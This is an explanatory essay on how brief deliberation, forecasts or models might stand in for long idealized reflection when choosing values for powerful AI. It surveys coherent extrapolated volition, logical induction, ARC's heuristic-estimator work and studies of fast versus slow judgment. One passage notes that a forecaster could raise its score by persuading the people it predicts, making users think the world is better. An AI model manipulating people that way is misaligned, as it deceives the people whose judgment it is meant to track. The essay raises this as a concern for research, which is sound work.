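# Short deliberation as a substitute for long idealized reflection

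## What is long idealized reflection, and why look for a shortcut?

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which people think for as long as they need, with better information and under good conditions, about what to value. Some views in ethics use it to explain what makes an action right, and some proposals for guiding powerful AI use it to settle what the AI should aim at. Nobody can carry out this process, so anyone who wants its conclusion has to estimate it from a substitute, such as a brief deliberation, a simulated one, or the direction in which moral opinion has been moving.

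Suppose someone is deciding whether people may keep chimpanzees in cages for medical research. In a day, she can read about what the experiments achieve and how the animals live, talk it over with a friend, and decide, say, that the practice is acceptable if the cages are large and the diseases serious. In a century, she could learn far more about what captivity is like for a chimpanzee, work through the arguments over which beings count morally, live among people who disagree with her, and find out how much of her first answer was simply what everyone around her thought. She might come to regard the cages as a crime, or she might keep her first answer and have better reasons for it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) put caged chimpanzees on a list of normal practices that people may one day see as they now see slavery. The list also includes sending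 children to school and not knowing the basic laws of physics. Some of it is playful, though it is hard to be sure which parts.

### Giving an AI a procedure instead of a list

Anyone who builds an AI able to act on a large scale has to give it a goal, and the obvious method is to write down a list of values. Yudkowsky's main objection is that such a list leaves out too much. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, which he represents as a sum, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅. If a programmer copies rough versions of only the first ten into the machine, it will disregard the other 235, and might, for example, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. A list also preserves the mistakes of whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky later remarked in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle.

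The Greeks needed a way to tell which changes of mind are improvements without knowing beforehand where those changes lead. Yudkowsky's candidates are the changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better. Having the machine predict what people would believe in a thousand years and adopt those beliefs would not have helped, because the machine's own actions would affect what people came to believe. If the machine instead predicted what people would believe without its influence, they might by then have tampered with their brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss.

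The philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for this general strategy is indirect normativity: the designer gives the AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. It passes the hard intellectual work to the AI, as *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out. The strategy fits into one line, and *Indirect decision theory* has a version of it for a single person:

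U(w) = how good this person would judge world w to be at the end of idealized reflection

Here U is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world w. The AI should take the action with the highest expected value of U. It doesn't need to know U to do this, but it must have an estimate of U, and a bad estimate will lead to bad actions even if the definition of U is sound.

### Two definitions of the process

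Yudkowsky introduces his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but defeat its purpose. In a sense Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, and that hypothetical choice is his volition. The full proposal extends this idea to humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Yudkowsky specifically excludes the person someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell. The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people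 can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

Three quantities determine how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is today, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wanted an AI facing too much spread and muddle to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He also wanted it to heed warnings at greater distance than it would follow instructions. For example, an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now grasp, is a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but probably not a reason to fill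 the world with them.

The 2004 proposal lacks the procedure itself, which Yudkowsky calls "something complicated". Even the instruction to imagine a person who "knew more" needs interpreting. Yudkowsky later described the whole scheme as far too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to fill the gap. Researchers would collect high-resolution data about one real person, and his definition then picks out the simplest mathematical system that matches the data, which amounts to a software emulation of the person. The emulated person lives in a hypothetical environment with vast computing power, can make copies of himself, and deliberates until he is ready to report what he values. The AI adopts those values without ever having to run the deliberation. According to the summary of Bostrom's discussion in *Superintelligence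 21*, a later part of the same reading guide, the AI would act on its best understanding of what the report would be while trying to learn more about it.

Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The drawback of its precision is that the outcome depends on one person's starting point and on his staying sane and well-meaning through an extremely strange experience. Coherent extrapolated volition draws on all of humanity instead, and is vaguer as a result.

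### The version that people would live through

Both of those reflections are hypothetical. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed one that humanity would actually carry out, the long reflection, a long, safe period for working out its values before taking irreversible steps. *What is existential security* quotes a three-phase strategy from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), in which humanity first reaches a point where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low, then undertakes the long reflection, and only then works to achieve its potential.

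Ord's stated aim for the period is a final answer to the question of which future would be best (quoted in *Reading List Preview*, 2022). If moral questions have true answers, the aim is to find the true one. If they don't, it is to find the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection or, if even convergence is impossible, the best available conciliation between the remaining views. According to *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord proposes a period of centuries or more, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute proposes perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill proposes perhaps a million.

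One worry about the plan is that the people most drawn to centuries of moral argument are unusual. *Reading List Preview* raises the possibility that they would come to dismiss everyone who disagrees as unreflective, and so leave out most of humanity's values while believing they were acting for everyone.

Another objection, which the Forum's entry credits to Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, is that making the world safe enough for a long reflection would itself require large and irreversible decisions about world government, settling space and enhancing human minds. These are the decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's (2024) *Long Reflection Reading List*, doubts that reflection will be a distinct phase at all. It may continue indefinitely as new questions arise. If either view is right, people will make some permanent choices before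 the long reflection has finished, and perhaps before it has started, so they will need at least a provisional idea of what it would conclude.

### Why an exact definition is not enough

A question can have a precisely defined answer that no one can compute. For example, a child can learn the rule for recognising a prime, but no computer could ever finish counting the primes below 10¹⁰⁰. Idealized reflection is out of reach for similar reasons and some others. Christiano's emulated human has more computing power than anyone could build, and nobody has the brain data needed to specify him. A person who "knew more" would know things that no one has yet discovered. Coherent extrapolated volition also depends on how billions of people would influence one another over a long time. Yudkowsky conceded that this is probably intractable to predict, though he thought it no more so than the volition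 of a single person.

The primes are also a reason for some hope. Mathematicians can say without counting that there are about 4.36 × 10⁹⁷ of them, because they have proved that a simple formula approximates the count and have bounded its error. An estimate of what a long reflection would conclude might in principle be good in the same way. But no theorem connects a day's thought to a century's, so any particular estimate needs evidence to support it.

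Checking whether the answer seems right is also a weak test. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. A correct account of where long reflection ends could look just as bad to the people who asked for it.

### Four shortcuts

A shortcut is a less demanding process whose result someone uses in place of the result of idealized reflection. It has to estimate the endpoint, meaning the conclusion that a long reflection would reach, or the spread of possible conclusions if there are several, as Yudkowsky allowed.

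The simplest shortcut is truncation, which means stopping a deliberation early and treating its current answer as final. A panel of citizens might discuss the chimpanzees for a weekend and vote, and a government might treat the result as the public's considered view. Truncation gives the right answer only if the considerations nobody has raised yet would not have changed the answer.

Another approach keeps the total amount of thinking large but divides it up. In factored cognition, people or models solve a hard question by answering many small ones, and none of them sees the whole question. One worker might summarise the evidence on chimpanzee memory while another checks an argument about consent and a third puts the results together. *Humans Consulting HCH* takes this idea to its limit by imagining a person who consults perfect imitations of herself, each of whom can do the same. Together,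 the workers' answers must preserve whatever a single thinker would have learned by holding the entire question in mind for years.

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can also take the place of humans by playing the participants in a discussion or predicting how it would end. The model must reproduce how people change their minds in response to arguments, which is different from reproducing the opinions they express beforehand.

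The last shortcut is to extrapolate from past moral change. Over several centuries many societies abolished slavery and gave more people the vote, and some now give legal protection to animals. Someone who extends that trend might predict that long reflection would condemn the cages. But only changes that came from better information and argument are evidence about what reflection would do, so they must be separated from changes that came from fashion, wealth or conquest.

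### Where the shortcuts might go wrong together

Shared bias is a bigger worry than random error, because averaging the estimates of a thousand weekend panels would remove most of the random error but leave any bias that all the panels share. The result would then look more certain than it is. There are reasons to suspect three such biases, and the example of the chimpanzees can illustrate each of them.

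People can reach some conclusions in a few steps from their starting views. Someone can conclude in a minute that caging laboratory animals is wrong because it makes them suffer. It takes much longer to find out what medicine would lose without animal experiments, or to decide whether an animal's interest in freedom is separate from its interest in not suffering. If the discussion ends early, people will have considered the quick conclusion but not the slower ones, whichever side those would have supported.

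Persuasive framings may also have too much influence. A panel that first sees a photograph of an infant chimpanzee behind bars will probably start with different sympathies from one that first sees a photograph of a sick child. Given enough time, the members might see both pictures, notice how the pictures affected them, and discount that effect, but they may not get that far in a weekend.

The remaining concern is that a group may agree too early. If the first few people to speak happen to agree, others may go along with them, and members with doubts may stop looking for arguments to support those doubts. From outside, this agreement looks the same as the convergence that Ord hoped a long reflection would produce. A language model that has learned from many such discussions could pick up the same habit and settle on a view early, even without group pressure.

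## What would make a short estimate of a long reflection a good one?

If a weekend panel gave the same answer about the chimpanzees' cages as a civilisation that had argued for a thousand years, the panel's answer would be a good estimate, but nobody can wait a thousand years to find out. Some notation helps describe what we can check sooner. Let J(t) be the probability that a person or group gives to "yes" after thinking about a question for time t, and J(T) the probability they would give after a much longer time T. For example, J(1 day) = 0.95 means that after a day they are 95% confident that the cages are acceptable. As T grows, J(T) should approach the endpoint, if there is one. If the order in which they hear the arguments changes the result, J(T) could take several values, and an estimate has to cover them all.

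Truncation reports J(t). A forecast reports the average value that J(T) can be expected to have, given what is known at time t:

F(t) = E[ J(T) | J(t), how similar questions have moved ]

E means the average over all cases matching the description after the bar. To make the forecast, someone would look up earlier questions on which people were about 95% confident after a day and check how confident those people were much later. If their average confidence had stayed the same, F(t) would equal J(t), and truncation would do no harm. Truncating therefore means forecasting no net change without checking those earlier cases.

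A person can expect reflection to change her confidence a lot, even if she expects no change on average. Someone who is 70% confident in a claim may know that more thought will make her certain that it is true or certain that it is false. If she sees a 70% chance of ending at 100% and a 30% chance of ending at 0%, her expected later confidence is still 70%, so she has no reason to change it now. But if she expects her later confidence to average 50%, she should lower it now.

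### Overweighting as predictable drift

The same idea gives a meaning to the complaint that a shortcut gives some conclusions too much weight. Take any feature x of a short deliberation, such as "the group reached its answer within ten minutes" or "the members saw a photograph first". The drift that goes with the feature is

D(x) = E[ J(T) − J(t) | x ]

A short deliberation overweights a feature if, when the feature is present, J(T) is consistently further than J(t) from the conclusion the feature favoured. For example, if quick answers of "yes" tend to weaken later, quickness had too much influence, and if they tend to get stronger, it had too little. If the changes cancel out, there is no bias to correct, even if individuals changed their minds a lot.

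The main attraction of this definition is that nobody has to know the right answer to use it. But it only works if the longer deliberation is better than the shorter one. Suppose the panel sees the photograph of the infant chimpanzee but never the one of the sick child. Its view may not drift at all if it talks for a month instead of a weekend, because the same bias affects both J(t) and J(T).

### What uncorrected drift can cost

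Suppose people are 95% confident in "yes" after the first day, and that they later reverse 30% of such answers. An action pays +1 if "yes" is right and −5 if it is wrong, while doing nothing pays 0. If we treat the later answer as the right one, the two methods value the action as follows:

Truncation: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = +0.70

Calibrated forecast: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × (−5) = −0.80

A person would take the action if she used truncation but not if she used the forecast. If she followed truncation a hundred times, she would expect to gain 70. She would actually gain 70 from the answers that lasted and lose 150 from the ones that didn't, a net loss of 80.

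The action breaks even when the probability of "yes" is 5/6, or about 83%. The two methods lead to different decisions because their estimates, 95% and 70%, fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If the loss from a mistake were only 1, the threshold would be 50%, and the action would be worth taking under either estimate, though its expected value would still differ (+0.90 against +0.40). Whether an estimate is good enough therefore depends on the stakes as well as the size of the error.

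The 30% figure is invented for the example. A real one has to come from people who judged a question quickly and judged it again after longer thought. It may also conceal a difference between kinds of answer. Suppose that people reached half of the answers quickly and half slowly, with these results:

| Answers | Later reversed | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Reached quickly | 50% | −2.00 |
| Reached slowly | 10% | +0.40 |
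| All together | 30% | −0.80 |

Calibration is not enough to make an estimate good. A forecaster who knows only that 70% of answers last will call every answer 70% likely to last. She is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates lead her to refuse every action, so she gains nothing. Another forecaster, who has recorded how fast people reached each answer, acts only on the answers reached slowly and gains an average of 0.20 per question. The estimates should also not be consistently too high or too low for answers that share any feature the forecaster could have noticed.

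### Being unsure of a fixed computation

A long reflection would take into account both ordinary facts that nobody has discovered yet, such as the long-term effects of captivity on chimpanzees, and the results of reasoning about things people already know. Uncertainty about those results is logical uncertainty, which means not knowing the outcome of a fixed computation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate it with a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because you didn't see the coin toss that determined its input, and you would have to look at the coin to find out. Or you might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you could calculate but haven't.

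Doubt about what Christiano's emulated human would report is of the second sort. Specifying the human's brain and environment determines the report, just as the definition of π determines its digits.

Ordinary probability theory can't describe this sort of doubt, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies every provable truth of arithmetic, including the truth about that digit, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same law, she would already accept everything that followed from her moral premises. She could learn new facts, but she could never change her mind just by thinking, and allowing people to do that is a large part of what reflection is for.

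### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues relax the theory by treating beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for 70% confidence. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to the list of proved claims while traders look for mistakes in the prices. If "yes" and "no" each sell for 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar, without knowing what the question is about. A set of beliefs that changes over time counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

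The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it takes a growing list of trading programs, puts each on a budget, gives the later ones less weight, and combines them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which that trader can make almost no money. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

The guarantees follow from asking what a trader could do if one of them failed. For example, if the price of a claim swung for ever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so the price has to settle down. A similar argument gives the property that matters most for forecasting a reflection:

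P_now(claim) ≈ E_now[ P_later(claim) ]

The inductor's current price for a claim equals the price it expects to set later. It also trusts its later judgment. Assuming that it will one day be more than 95% sure of a claim, it gives the claim a probability of at least about 95%, even if it now finds the claim unlikely without that assumption.

A logical inductor can also assign high probability to theorems before the theorem prover proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones whose proofs were far beyond him. People who want a shortcut to long reflection hope for similarly well-founded confidence in the conclusion of an argument too long to carry out.

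The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that they describe only what happens eventually. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the inductor stays within it on a given sequence of claims, but that day may be arbitrarily far off. No computable rule can even tell us how long to wait before the inductor assigns a high price to a provable claim. If one could, we could find out whether any claim has a proof by searching for one while watching the price. A price that was still low after the deadline would show that no proof exists. Logicians have shown that no procedure can settle this question for every claim. One could also replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense, and the sequence would still qualify as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

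The results about bias also depend on feedback. If the inductor learns whether earlier claims were true before it assigns a probability to the next one, its average error shrinks to zero. Without such feedback, the average error is only guaranteed to keep returning close to zero, and it may be large in between. For example, suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each group are all true if a particular digit of π, too remote to compute, is even, and all false if it is odd. The right probability for each claim is 50%, but a reasoner who says so may see a billion claims in a row turn out true and look very badly calibrated.

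Moral questions probably come in groups too. If a long reflection concluded that animals have a strong interest in freedom for its own sake, that would change the answers to questions about laboratory cages, zoos, farms and aquariums together. So a forecaster with a record of a thousand questions might have seen only a handful of independent changes of mind.

### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

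Judging a short estimate of a long reflection on one question requires a standard that applies to a single estimate and doesn't hold only in the infinite limit. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), most of whom were at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches AI alignment, look for such a standard in mathematics in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They study a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a best guess at Y's value, written G(Y | Π). G takes account of the arguments it is given but doesn't generate new ones.

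Their main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and so averages 4.5, which makes the first estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises this to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate has fallen to the true value, 78, but nobody who had seen only the first few digits could have known which way it would move.

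The formal version of this is called iterated estimation. If Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

In words, the estimator's guess about what it will think after hearing more arguments should match what it thinks now. Here Π′ stands for a day's arguments and Π for a century's.

Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator could satisfy the equation trivially, by recognising when it is being asked to predict its own later estimate and repeating its current one. A panel could do the same by answering "the same as now" whenever anyone asks what it will think in a hundred years. It would satisfy iterated estimation perfectly, but it would be practising truncation. A panel's confidence that its view will last is therefore not evidence that it has made a good forecast.

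The obvious remedy is to check the errors against real outcomes. Christiano and colleagues borrow a condition for this from research on algorithmic fairness. With F as the forecast, and X equal to 1 when some feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the condition reads

E[ ( J(T) − F ) × X ] = 0

This means that the forecast is right on average in the cases that have the feature. If the condition fails, adding some multiple of X to the forecast will reduce its average squared error.

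An estimate can be right on average and still fail this test. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers that average zero. The estimate 3c₂ has the correct average, but it ignores c₁, so anyone who knows c₁ can predict whether it will be too high or too low. A panel that thought carefully about animal suffering but never considered medical benefits would have a similar problem.

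Christiano and colleagues tried this approach on two mathematical problems and concluded that it was unlikely to succeed as a general account of good estimation. In one problem, finding a linear estimator that passed the test was as hard as counting problems with no known efficient method. In the other, an estimator passed for three chosen features but sometimes gave negative values for a quantity that must be positive. Checking a forecaster of human judgments for drift is still worthwhile because it can reveal a bias. But a forecaster could pass on every feature that anyone thought to check and still give absurd answers to particular questions.

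ARC has since turned to the more concrete goal of estimating the average output of a program, such as a neural network, at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same amount of computing time (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). The estimator has to reason from the program's structure and may not assume that the inputs it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose a rough argument puts a program's average output at 0, and the program then returns 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible ones. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The estimator ARC wants would give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 if n is large, until it received an explanation of why the program keeps returning 1.

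ARC reports that such methods now compete with sampling on several problems with a random structure, and one of its researchers describes a method that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple neural networks with random weights. ARC still has no formal definition of the kind of reasoning it requires. This work adds to the question of long reflection a distinction between forecasting from a record of how similar deliberations have gone and forecasting from an understanding of why this one will go a certain way.

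### Kosoy's objection and Christiano's reply

In an online discussion about how an AI might learn human values, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered having it predict the results of very long human deliberation. She thought the idea worth exploring, but exact prediction might take too much computation, and it is hard to define a valid "approximate prediction" without having specified the AI's goal in some other way. For instance, if the deliberation would end in a thousand-page report, a predicted report might differ from it only by leaving out a crucial "not". To judge whether this is a close approximation, people would need to know which differences matter, which they were supposed to learn from the report.

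Christiano agreed that exact prediction was infeasible, but he didn't want the AI to produce a predicted report. If U is whatever the deliberation would output, the AI should choose the action with the highest expected U, given its uncertainty about U. In the earlier example, it would give "yes" a probability of 70%, value the action at −0.80 and not take it, without having to decide whether "yes" was approximately the right answer. *Indirect decision theory* also describes a version in which the reflection judges actions instead of possible worlds. Christiano adds that the reflection needs to be only as good as the AI at foreseeing consequences, because a consequence that the AI can't anticipate couldn't have guided its choice. He expects the AI to behave sensibly while it is still unsure what the person would conclude.

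This is a good answer to the problem of definition. An error in the forecast now matters only through its effect on the AI's choices, so nobody has to say in advance how much two reports resemble each other. But an expected value depends on a prior, meaning the probabilities the AI starts with before it has evidence about how such reflections end. Two AIs could follow Christiano's rule exactly and still act differently. One that starts out treating a confident first-day answer as 95% reliable will take the action in the example, and one that starts at 70% will not. The rule doesn't determine which of them is right. Christiano grants part of this in the same essay, where he writes that no "sleight of hand" can avoid the algorithmic problem of reasoning about expected values.

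Kosoy doubted that a sound prior would be available for every long computation. She argued that, in general, an efficient predictor may need built-in hints that take as much computation to produce as the answers themselves. She also suggested that our sense of which mathematical statements are likely to be true comes from the ones with short proofs or refutations, and that a predictor trained on those would do very poorly on statements in general. If moral questions are similar, a forecaster trained on questions people settle in a week may learn little about the ones that take a thousand years.

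Christiano accepted that an optimal predictor is almost certainly impossible, but he thought a person can still try, as well as she is able, to do what an elaborate process of reflection would recommend, even if she can't simulate it. He thought this would be good enough from an AI too, because the AI would need near-optimal judgment only for shorter-term tasks such as gathering resources. That seems right when most of the plausible conclusions recommend the same action for now. In the +1/−5 example they recommend different actions, so the AI's best effort can be no better than its estimate of the probability of "yes".

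Kosoy herself preferred to infer people's values from their behaviour, using a model of how limited reasoners make mistakes. One of her examples is a sick person who thinks homeopathy probably works, even though she has seen the results of a controlled trial. The patient takes the conventional pill if she has time to work out what the trial implies, and the homeopathic one if she doesn't. An AI with a good model of her would conclude that she wants to recover and would give her the conventional pill in either case. Christiano asked how this would work for a committee that hadn't yet found a good compromise among its members. He couldn't see how to recover the compromise from the committee's decisions except by inferring how it would reflect and then running that process. If he is right, Kosoy's method also requires a forecast of J(T).

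### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasts over short periods can be checked against what people later conclude, which none of these theories makes possible for long ones. Researchers can ask people for a judgment after an hour and have a forecaster predict what the same people will think after a week. After a few hundred questions, they can see which features are associated with changes in judgment, and the forecaster can correct for them. The forecaster must not be able to influence the people it is predicting, or it could improve its score by persuading them. The ARC researcher describes a similar problem for any AI that defers to a user's eventual judgment, which is how to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

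Nobody can score a forecast about the next thousand years. Another participant in the discussion with Kosoy made the same complaint about methods for extracting a person's values. People can test short-term predictions of human behaviour against reality, but they get no feedback if the extraction method is wrong. Christiano similarly said that guarantees that hold only in the long run have "no teeth" in practice unless the AI can train on cases as complex as the one that matters.

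Betting doesn't solve the problem. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that a market which pays out only when someone proves a claim is a market on whether the claim is provable. Similarly, a market that paid out on the verdict of a panel next year would forecast the panel's verdict, not the endpoint of the long reflection. The logical inductor deals with unprovable claims by checking a trader's holdings against every assignment of true and false logically consistent with what has been proved so far. This makes the prices of "yes" and "no" add up to a dollar, but it can't make either price accurate if the question never gets an answer.

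Suppose people reverse 10% of their one-hour answers within a week, and each tenfold increase in thinking time adds the same number of reversals. One forecaster assumes that a week is long enough for every important consideration to come up, so the total stays at 10%. Another assumes that the pattern continues, so people would reverse about 31% of the answers within a thousand years, or about 8.8 million hours. With the same payoffs as before, the first forecaster values the action at +0.40 and the second at about −0.86. Their records over an hour, a day and a week are identical, so scoring them at those lengths can't show which of them to believe.

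An explanation of why people's views should settle after a week, or keep changing, could favour one forecaster over the other. ARC is looking for this sort of understanding in neural networks. The ARC researcher considers an AI's guess about an idealized future self one of the best current answers to the question of what AI should be aligned to. The researcher also thinks this question is the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and expects that ARC won't be able to test any techniques for it for years.

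## Do quick judgments predict what the same person concludes after longer thought?

Researchers can check a forecast of what someone will think in five minutes by waiting five minutes and asking. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) appears to be the first direct attempt to make such forecasts. Because slow judgments are expensive to collect, the researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm could learn to predict them mainly from fast ones. For example, a student choosing a video lecture would like to know what someone thought of it after checking its sources, but checking them might take five hours per lecture. A website can collect millions of clicks and likes at almost no cost.

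In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides about an earlier pilot, lead researcher Evans connects this to AI that acts on people's behalf. Such an AI could take whichever action a person would approve of most after, say, five days' thought. If developers train it on snap reactions instead, it may do well at first, because snap reactions often match considered ones. Evans expects the two to agree less often as the AI gets better at producing actions that people like at first sight.

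### Two tasks and three time limits

The first task was Fermi estimation, working out a rough answer from what one already knows. People judged whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle between the hands of a clock at 1:45, comes to less than 15 million. They were not supposed to look anything up. In the second task, Politifact, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on each statement. In both tasks people answered with a probability and tried to get as close as possible to the correct answer, which counted as 0 or 1.

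People answered each question three times. On a Fermi question they had 15 seconds for the fast judgment, another 60 for the medium one and another 180 for the slow one. On a Politifact question the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could stop early, so even the slow judgment came after at most about four minutes on a Fermi question and eight on a Politifact question.

| Task | Judgments | People | Questions | Most time allowed |
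|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 18,577 | 619 | 2,379 | 4 min 15 s |
| Politifact | 7,974 | 594 | 1,769 | 8 min |

The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and half of them answered five questions or fewer. Many first answers were 50%, and people moved towards 0% or 100% as they thought. Those who were confident from the start were less likely to change their answers. The researchers could therefore learn something about a person's later answer from the quick one, and a quick answer of 50% meant that the person hadn't made up her mind.

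### How well the algorithms did

The algorithms had to predict particular people's slow judgments on particular questions. Their error was the average squared difference between prediction and judgment, so a prediction of 70% for someone who answered 90% has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Several of the methods came from collaborative filtering, which film websites use to predict a customer's rating from those of people with similar tastes.

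To test what happens when slow judgments are scarce, Evans and colleagues masked, or hid, some of them during training. Under the heaviest masking, the algorithms received only the fast judgment for 90% of person-question pairs, the fast and medium judgments for 7%, and all three for 3%.

| Prediction method | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, heavy masking |
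|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Average response, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm reduced the error by 29% on Fermi and 10% on Politifact, compared with always guessing 50%. With heavy masking, the reductions were 19% and 7%. In percentage points, guessing 50% was typically off by about 37 on both tasks, while the best algorithm was off by 31 on Fermi and 35 on Politifact, which isn't much of an improvement.

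The last row of the table comes from a method that is told whether each statement is true and predicts the average response that people give to true statements or to false ones. On Politifact, it beat every algorithm that lacked this information. But another method with the same information, which predicted that everyone would be certain of the truth, had errors of 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than guessing 50%. Predicting what is true is different from predicting what someone will believe after eight minutes, even if the two would coincide after long enough reflection.

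These figures are also weaker evidence than they seem about whether a person's quick judgment predicts their slow one. For each slow judgment the algorithms had to predict, Evans and colleagues always removed that person's medium answer from the training data, and they removed the fast answer 80% of the time. The algorithms were therefore mostly predicting one person's slow judgment from other people's answers. They would probably have done better if they had always seen the person's own fast answer.

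### Why the attempt failed

Evans and colleagues say their dataset is unlikely to be a good test of the idea, mainly because the fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Many questions were so easy that people were almost certain of the answer, and others were so hard that their estimates stayed close to 50%. The researchers recommend tasks that need more thought and research, where a little extra work makes the answer a little better.

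The researchers also couldn't distinguish differences between people from noise. When they ranked participants on a random half of the answers and checked the ranking against the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled. With nothing masked, the most accurate algorithm on both tasks pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored who had given them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extrapolate a particular person's values, because a forecaster would need to know how that person's thinking would develop differently from other people's, and five answers are not enough to find out.

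The algorithms couldn't make much use of the questions' wording either, because each task had fewer than 2,500 questions. Language models may not have this weakness, because they start with general knowledge. Evans and colleagues suggested trying questions that depend on preferences. They asked researchers to rate machine learning papers by how useful the papers were for their own work, but too few volunteered for them to analyse the results.

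The earlier pilot found a larger gap between fast and slow. Its participants were paid workers, about 250 per task, who answered under four time limits, from 5 seconds to 320 on Fermi and from 20 seconds to 540 on Politifact. Accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest answers to 79% for the slowest on Fermi, and from 56% to 65% on Politifact. But the squared error on Politifact tended to get worse with time, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Suppose someone starts at 50% on every question, which gives a squared error of 0.25, and after some research gives 90% to whichever answer she favours. If she is right 65% of the time, her error is now

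0.65 × 0.1² + 0.35 × 0.9² = 0.29

Extra time can improve a person's judgment of which side is right while making her confidence less accurate. Even though she knows more than she did at first, someone relying on her stated probabilities may be better off using her first ones.

Evans also counted changes of mind, meaning answers that crossed from one side of 50% to the other. On Politifact, 12% of answers crossed in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The figures for Fermi were 13%, 13% and 6%. People seemed to be settling on their answers, even though each time limit was three or four times as long as the one before. But most used much less time than they had, so the fourth-period figures may be low because people had stopped thinking.

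### Two minutes with a moral argument

Questions about whales and voting records have correct answers that someone can look up, but people who think longer about the caged chimpanzees may be responding to moral arguments as well as finding facts. In 2012 the psychologists Paxton, Ungar and Greene published an experiment on whether time to think makes people more responsive to a good moral argument.

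The study's 142 participants, from a volunteer pool at Harvard, read a story about an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who choose to have sex. The story is written to leave as little harm as possible for a reader to object to. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument that Mark and Julie had done nothing wrong, and rated the siblings' behaviour either at once or after two minutes. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had the extra time. This interaction between time and argument had a partial eta squared of 0.04, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. A forecaster could have used such a result, because it would mean that quick moral judgments give too little weight to good arguments and that two minutes is enough to start correcting them.

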